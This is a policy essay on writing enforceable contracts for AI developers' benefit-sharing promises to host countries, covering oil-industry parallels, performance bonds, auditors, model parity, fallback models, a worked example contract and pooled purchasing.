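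Arms control shows that genuine safety rules can also entrench an advantage. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, and Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has caused growing resentment. Narrow AI tools for crop diseases or tutoring raise far fewer security concerns, so security is a poor excuse for failing to deliver them.

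### Sovereign oil and sovereign AI

Yew and colleagues argue that technology companies have turned sovereignty into a product. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others sell "sovereign" data centres, cloud services or models, which lets them define the word. The paper compares them with the American and British companies that ran the Middle East's oil industry before governments nationalised it.

Aramco, then American-owned, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country, and hired historians and political scientists to help promote that view. Nvidia describes its work with governments in similar language. In Iran, the British company that later became BP responded to disputes over profits with formulas for calculating royalties. This shifted the argument from who should control the oil to how to calculate the royalties, and Britain kept control. An offset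 credit formula can have the same effect. In South Africa, officials could point to billions in credits while most of the promised investment never came.

The parallel is strongest for training. Oil-producing countries gained formal ownership in the 1970s, but many had learned mainly to operate foreign companies' machinery. British oil companies' training programmes were meant to make workers more productive, and they produced few experts who could run an oilfield. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but companies that use it in a finished product need a licence that starts at $4,500 a year for each chip. Yew and colleagues want governments to separate training in one company's tools from skills that work with any tools. The distinction is useful, although programmers can probably transfer more of their skills to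 a rival's software than drillers could to a different rig.

They also admit that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host country owned, whereas AI companies come to sell. Oil is also found only in particular places, while Nvidia tells every country that it can produce its own AI. Yew and colleagues answer that AI companies take resources too, including electricity, land and the data people generate by using their services.

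Other differences matter more for bargaining. Saudi Arabia could take over Aramco because the oil was under its own territory. A government that seized a data centre would get a building and ageing chips, but not the developer's next model. Unlike oil companies, some AI developers have given away copies of their models that anyone can keep using, and AI has become 13 times cheaper in a year, which oil never did. A country that depends on AI has less power over its supplier than an oil state had, but it can replace the supplier more easily, at least for tasks that do not need the newest model.

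The evidence in the paper comes largely from company blogs, marketing material and histories of the oil industry. It shows how companies describe sovereignty but does not measure what countries gained from the products. The choice of the Middle East also favours the pessimistic case. Norway let in many of the same foreign oil companies and still ended up with suppliers that sell worldwide.

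## Terms for an enforceable AI promise

A government can prevent many broken promises by deciding, before it signs, what evidence of delivery it will accept and what the developer will lose if it fails to deliver. Each term in the table addresses a failure seen in offset and local content regimes or in the AI deals signed so far.

| Term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A named beneficiary with the right to sue | Most of the people OpenAI's profit cap was meant to help could not go to court over it |
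| A baseline measured before signing | South African auditors could not tell new jobs from old ones |
| Credit only for verified results | Siemens earned credit for spending on training, however little the trainees learned |
| No credit in advance | Saab kept its credits after the Denel turnaround failed |
| An independent auditor with access to data | Nobody in the British government audited £14 billion of AI commitments |
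| Public reports on each promise | India declined to give details of 15 companies that missed deadlines |
| A performance bond larger than the cost of delivery | India's 5 percent fine was cheaper than teaching anyone to design an engine |
| Parity with the developer's best commercial model | A developer can move free users to a weaker model without changing the number of users |
| Notice before withdrawal | Scale AI shut out whole countries overnight |
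| A fallback model | A ministry that loses a hosted service has its data but no model |

### Who can sue

The right to sue should go to an organisation that will notice a breach and has a reason to pursue it. A minister who announced the deal may prefer to keep quiet about a breach, so the contract can also give the right to another party, such as a teachers' college whose staff were to receive the training.

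The *Community Benefits Agreement Template* from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, is a model contract for places that host data centres, and it works in a similar way. A coalition of residents signs it with the developer, and a board with a local majority can start a process that leads to an audit, mediation or arbitration. The contract binds any company that later takes over the project. Only the signatories and their successors have rights under it, so a resident outside the coalition could not enforce it.

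The parties should also agree when the time limit for a lawsuit begins. If it begins when the auditor reports a breach, a beneficiary owed a payment in 2040 will not lose its claim before learning of the breach. Some legal systems restrict such clauses, so the choice of governing law matters.

### Results that an auditor can test

OpenAI has already met one precise, dated obligation. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave its foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, records that the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The site complains that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now outside the company's board. OpenAI did only what the term required,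 which is a reason to choose the required number of directors carefully. The attorney general could also go to court to enforce the term, which a foreign ministry with a non-binding memorandum cannot do.

"Train 300 engineers" is a poor term because the developer can satisfy it by enrolling 300 people. A better term would require 300 engineers to pass a practical test a year after the course by moving a working public service to another company's model without help. They should take the same test before the course, so that the developer gets no credit for people who could already pass. Waiting a year to test them again gives the developer a reason to keep helping them after the course. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), most current AI aid projects provide help in phases and lack continuous support or ways to pass on knowledge.

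Some proposals would put standard values on such contributions. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025), from a group of think tanks that advises the G20, suggests frameworks for valuing data, computing power and experts' time, which would make offers easier to compare. But AI prices fall so fast that any fixed value would soon inflate the developer's credit. A government would do better to count accounts, working servers and qualified people, and use money only to calculate what the developer owes for a shortfall.

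### An auditor with access to the data

An auditor who cannot see the developer's records can only repeat what the developer reports. The contract should let the auditor see how many accounts exist, which model serves them and how often the service fails, but not what teachers type.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested similar access for auditors of the largest data centres, who would receive detailed, anonymised usage reports so that governments would find out about undeclared training runs. He also described a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of that work. A university promised 1,000 chips might adapt the technique to check that they exist and are free for it to use, though an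 auditor would still have to visit to see whether anyone was using them.

The beneficiary should choose the auditor, and the developer should pay. The NAACP template requires audits at least once a year at the developer's expense, but it lets the developer select the auditor after consulting the community board. This creates a conflict of interest, which Brazil's local content certifiers also have.

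Each public report should list, for every school or clinic, what was due, what the auditor accepted and what the auditor rejected, with reasons.

### Setting the bond

A performance bond is money that the developer deposits with a third party, usually a bank, and forfeits if it does not deliver. Under the supplier's decision rule, a developer with nothing else at stake will deliver only if failing would cost it more than delivering, so the bond must exceed the cost of delivery. The government does not know that cost, but it can ask other firms what they would charge for the same work and add a margin.

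Basing the bond on the price of hiring someone else to finish the job also makes it easier to defend in court, because that price is a reasonable estimate of the loss. American courts generally expect such an estimate, and English judges can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

The contract should divide the bond among the promises, so that a missing engineer and a missing server each trigger a set payment. The bank should pay when the auditor certifies a shortfall, and any arbitration should come afterwards, so that legal fees do not discourage the government from claiming. The beneficiary should spend the money on the missing benefit and publish how it was spent.

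### Keeping access

Parity means the ministry gets the best model the developer sells to ordinary business customers, at the same time and with the same limits. An auditor can test this cheaply by sending the same few hundred questions to a ministry account and a commercial account on the same day.

Developers keep some models off general sale. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) describes how Anthropic first restricted its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, and how OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users. A ministry could ask to apply for such models on the same terms as an American company, but should not expect to skip the vetting.

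A notice clause might require a year's warning before the service ends and six months' warning before the developer retires a version. The developer will want exceptions for dangerous uses and government orders, and it has grounds to ask for them. Merchant reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. A notice clause would not have bound the government, but it could have settled what the developer owed its customers, such as a refund for the lost months and immediate help in switching to the fallback.

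One possible fallback is escrow, which companies already use for software. A third party holds a copy of the program and releases it if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting it. A developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. But it would be reluctant to store its newest model abroad, and an export ban could block the release just when the ministry needed the weights.

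An open-weight model that already runs on the ministry's own computers avoids most of these problems. The contract should name one that the ministry has downloaded, because future releases are uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release powerful models openly only after showing that the models are safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access for developing regions among the benefits of open weights, but does not treat those benefits as enough to justify releasing any particular model. If governments and developers follow this advice, some of the most capable models may never be available as fallbacks.

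The local servers must be able to run the fallback at a useful speed. Leicht observes in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a developer can lock in a country without a restrictive clause by supplying infrastructure optimized for its own models. Testing a rival's model on the servers before accepting them would expose this kind of lock-in.

### A worked contract

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country gives an AI developer land, a power connection and tax relief. In return, the developer makes four promises to be completed over five years:

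- **Access:** accounts on its best commercial model for 20,000 teachers and clinic staff, in addition to the 4,000 who already have one. Each account costs the developer $100 a year, or $10 million in total.
- **Engineers:** 300 people who pass the practical test a year after their course, at $50,000 each, or $15 million.
- **Servers:** machines in the country that can run the service, at $15 million.
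- **Handover:** local staff who can run the fallback model on those servers for 30 days with the developer's connection switched off. Preparing them costs $10 million.

Delivery therefore costs $50 million. The government sets the bond 20 percent higher, at $60 million, and divides it among the promises in the same proportions.

Five years later, the developer has issued 20,000 accounts, but 4,000 went to the staff who already had one. In the last two years it moved all 20,000 to a cheaper model. It spent $5 million on courses for 1,000 people. A year later, 120 of them passed the test, but 30 of those had also passed it before the course. The servers work, and the data centre cost $40 million including the servers, of which a local partner paid $25 million. When the auditor disconnected the developer, the service failed on the second day.

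A lenient office would value the accounts at their list price of $25 a month, multiply the training money by four, and credit the developer with the whole data centre. The auditor would count only what met the terms.

| Promise | Lenient record | What the auditor accepts | Accepted value | Bond pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $30m | 48,000 of 100,000 account-years | $4.8m of $10m | $6.2m |
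| Engineers | $20m | 90 of 300 | $4.5m of $15m | $12.6m |
| Servers | $40m | All | $15m of $15m | $0 |
| Handover | Included with the servers | None | $0 of $10m | $12m |
| Total | $90m | | $24.3m of $50m | $30.8m |

If the obligation had been $90 million in credit, the lenient office would have recorded it as fully met. The auditor finds that the developer delivered 49 percent of what it promised. The developer saved at most $25.2 million by delivering less and loses $30.8 million, so it would have done better to deliver in full. With a fine of 5 percent of the audited shortfall, it would have paid about $1.3 million and kept the rest of its savings.

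The bond works only if the cost estimate is roughly right. If training an engineer who could pass cost $80,000, the developer would rather forfeit $60,000, and the government would need a larger bond for that promise. The access promise also has to specify the best model on sale, because today's model would soon cost the developer very little to provide.

The country also has to supply the names of staff, working internet connections and enough candidates for the courses. If it does not, the affected accounts or course places should count as delivered, so that the developer does not pay for the ministry's mistakes. The contract therefore pays for working accounts, whether or not anybody uses them. The auditor should still publish the usage figures, because 16,000 new accounts that nobody opens would be a reason not to renew the deal.

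### Australia's approvals for access

Merchant believes Australia cannot build leading models itself, citing one estimate that doing so would cost around US$500 billion. She proposes that it instead negotiate access with the American government, AI developers and the companies that build data centres.

Australia already has leverage over the last group because it controls land, energy and planning approvals. The government has published expectations for data-centre developers and will make them part of mandatory standards for AI. Merchant would make approvals and grid connections depend on commitments about the capacity, continuity and price of computing for sensitive government and commercial uses. She wants AI developers to offer parity with what American customers get, prompt access to new releases and a price ceiling for Australian businesses. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI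 Economic Zones for data center permitting* describes a similar, earlier OpenAI proposal, under which US states would speed up permits and receive a portion of the computing power for local use.

The proposal is strong on parity and continuity, and it asks for commitments while the government can still refuse a permit. It does not include an auditor, a baseline or a bond. Once a data centre is running, Australia could penalise the operator only by restricting the site's power or permits, which could also cut off Australian users. Approving the site in stages, each dependent on the previous year's results, would preserve some leverage.

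A condition on a data centre also may not bind the company that controls the model. Merchant describes a A$7 billion partnership in which the Australian company NEXTDC owns the data centre, while OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud. NEXTDC could accept every condition and still be unable to guarantee access to a model, so Australia would need OpenAI and Microsoft to sign as well.

Merchant relies on politics to keep the American side to its commitments, arguing that a public agreement makes it harder for Washington to withdraw access from an ally. Her evidence is mixed, since she reports that the United States was able to suspend a technology agreement with Britain because the text tied it to unrelated trade talks. She recommends that Australia avoid such a link, which would remove one pretext for suspension but would not stop a government that had decided to withdraw access.

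### OpenAI's promises to American towns

OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, published on 5 November 2026, introduced a National Community Compact for places in the United States that host its data centres. The company will write a local compact for every future campus it owns and operates. Its main commitments, as listed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), are to pay for the electricity and related infrastructure, publish annual progress reports, and report on hiring and apprenticeships. Before major spending begins, it will also provide financial assurances to protect other electricity customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project.

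Of the AI promises examined here, these assurances come closest to a performance bond. They protect residents from paying for an unfinished project, but they do not compensate a town if the promised jobs never arrive. The compact also includes a measured baseline, but only for noise, with independent studies before a campus opens and every year afterwards. Neither EconoTimes nor Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, mentions a right for residents to sue or an independent audit of the hiring figures.

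Limiting the promise to campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates" could exclude many sites, because the company often rents from others. In Ohio, where SB Energy is developing the campus, OpenAI has separately promised yearly reports on hiring, community investment, water and energy. OpenAI and residents are still discussing the local compact that will turn the company's principles into "specific, public measures".

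Some of the benefits are easy to check. OpenAI put $4.8 million into free school meals for all 14,000 students in Effingham County, Georgia, about $340 per student. An auditor could check school records to confirm that the meals were served, and the previous year's records to see how many students already ate free.

OpenAI's policy proposals go further than its compact. The company wants the law to require that tax incentives come with public terms, measurable commitments and ways to recover the money when developers fall short. It also accepts that voluntary commitments need support from federal, state and local rules. A foreign ministry negotiating with OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same terms.

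The announcement came two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data-centre construction, and voters in many places approved measures against such projects. On the day of the announcement, Google made a similar promise on electricity costs for a site in Wyoming, and Anthropic had made one in February. The timing suggests that developers accept firmer terms when hosts can plausibly refuse their projects.

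| Term | Australian proposal | OpenAI compact | NAACP template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary who can enforce it | The government, through approvals | None reported | The residents' coalition |
| Baseline | No | Noise only | Impact study before permits |
| Independent audit | No | Noise studies | At least yearly |
| Public reports | No | Yearly | Public dashboard |
| Money at stake | No | Assurances for electricity customers | Return of subsidies, rising penalties |
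| Parity and continuity of access | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant |

### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a proposal broader than a single contract. It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries need to have in place before they can benefit. The third pillar is a useful addition to the terms above, because a contract that guarantees parity needs an agreed list of capabilities the developer may withhold. Without that list, either side can argue about the meaning of "dangerous" after a dispute has begun.

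*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives examples from a workshop that fed into the framework, including shared public infrastructure for AI, a review of what AI systems do after release, and patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together. Workshop participants wanted signatories at the New Delhi summit to commit in the final declaration to open-weight models and representative datasets.

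These mechanisms would widen the choice of benefits, but the summary does not attach a bond, an auditor or a right to sue to any of them. A summit declaration would also create only a weak duty, since no country could use it to claim a particular dataset. The review after release, which would document benefits and harms in developing countries, comes closest to an audit. A government could use its methods to measure a baseline.

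In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7, a group of rich democracies, for more legally binding commitments, including enforceable guarantees of access to computing power, data and models, with continuity clauses and protection for countries' data. Their short paper does not specify who would enforce the guarantees or what a country could claim after a breach. The proposal would still make a good opening demand for a group of buyers.

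### Pooled purchasing

A country of three million people has little chance of getting these terms alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an international body that would pool money from member states and development programmes, then buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Bioni and colleagues want G7 governments to adopt common rules for buying AI, including data portability, partly to combine their purchasing power. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* records a panel that looked to Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, as a model for sharing computing power.

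Vaccine purchasing offers good evidence for pooling. Since the late 1970s, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines together through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization, and members pay the same price. Pooling also suits model access because every ministry can use much the same service, though training courses and servers need more local variation.

Pooling also makes enforcement cheaper. Suppose an auditor costs one country $500,000 a year, or 5 percent of the $10 million a year in the worked contract. If ten countries with the same contract shared the tests and the auditor for $2 million a year, the cost would fall to 2 percent. They could also borrow the cross-default clause from bank lending, which would let all ten cancel if the developer seriously breached its contract with one. The developer would then have more to lose by failing a small country,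 so the members could accept a smaller bond.

A pool can break up if the developer offers its largest member a better private deal. Members could agree that anyone who accepts such an offer must obtain it for the others too. Pooling also gives little protection when a government blocks exports. COVAX, the scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for much of the world, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier that spring, and COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. An AI buyers' group would face the same risk from the US government, so it would still need a fallback.

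Without a pool, small countries can still improve their position by deciding what they want. Leicht argues that developers are too stretched to work out what each country needs, so a government with a clear list is a more attractive customer. PRS Legislative Research reports that India's Public Accounts Committee cited Singapore and Taiwan, which reserve offset investment for chosen fields.

### Strict terms and suppliers who leave

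Some developers will refuse a bond because it uses up part of their credit with a bank and may appear in their accounts. The direct cost is modest, though. If a bank charged 1 percent a year and the $60 million bond shrank by $12 million each year, the fees would come to $1.8 million over five years, or less than 4 percent of the cost of delivery. The developer would probably add the fees to its price.

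A developer's refusal to post the bond can also suggest that it expects to fall short, since a developer that expects to deliver pays only the fee, while one that doesn't could lose the whole bond. But an honest developer may refuse if the result depends on things it cannot control, such as whether trainees turn up, so the contract has to allocate those risks.

Competition for data centres limits how much a government can demand. Merchant puts announced investment by the large American cloud companies at about US$36.2 billion in India, $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia, so a company that dislikes Australian terms could build in another country. A government facing this competition should ask for less before it gives up enforcement. In the worked contract, the developer delivered $24.3 million of the $50 million in benefits it had promised. A promise half the size, secured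 by a bond, would have brought the country about as much, and officials could have planned around it.

### Targets that outlast the technology

A contract that names a model will be out of date within months, long before a five-year term ends. Parity solves this for access because the standard moves with the market. It would also work better for prices. A promise to charge Australian firms no more than comparable American customers pay would protect them better than Merchant's price ceiling, which could soon be far above what anyone pays for a given capability.

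Training tests can also avoid naming products. For example, a test could ask trainees to move a public service from one model to another, which should remain a useful skill even if both models are new. The examiner can update the exercise each year if the developer gets enough notice to change its courses.

A country's needs may change more than the technology does. Leicht expects many governments to want something entirely different within five years, and gives the example of a country that buys a large cluster for training models and later needs small, fast systems for its factories. A review in the second or third year would let both sides replace one promise with another that costs about as much to deliver. The auditor should check the cost and publish the change.

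Flexibility also lets a developer escape its promises, as Brazil's oil companies did when they won auctions with high promises and later switched to lower ones. The parties should therefore be able to exchange a promise only before it falls due. A developer that misses the deadline for its 300 engineers should lose the part of the bond covering them, and could then offer the factory systems as a new promise with a separate bond.
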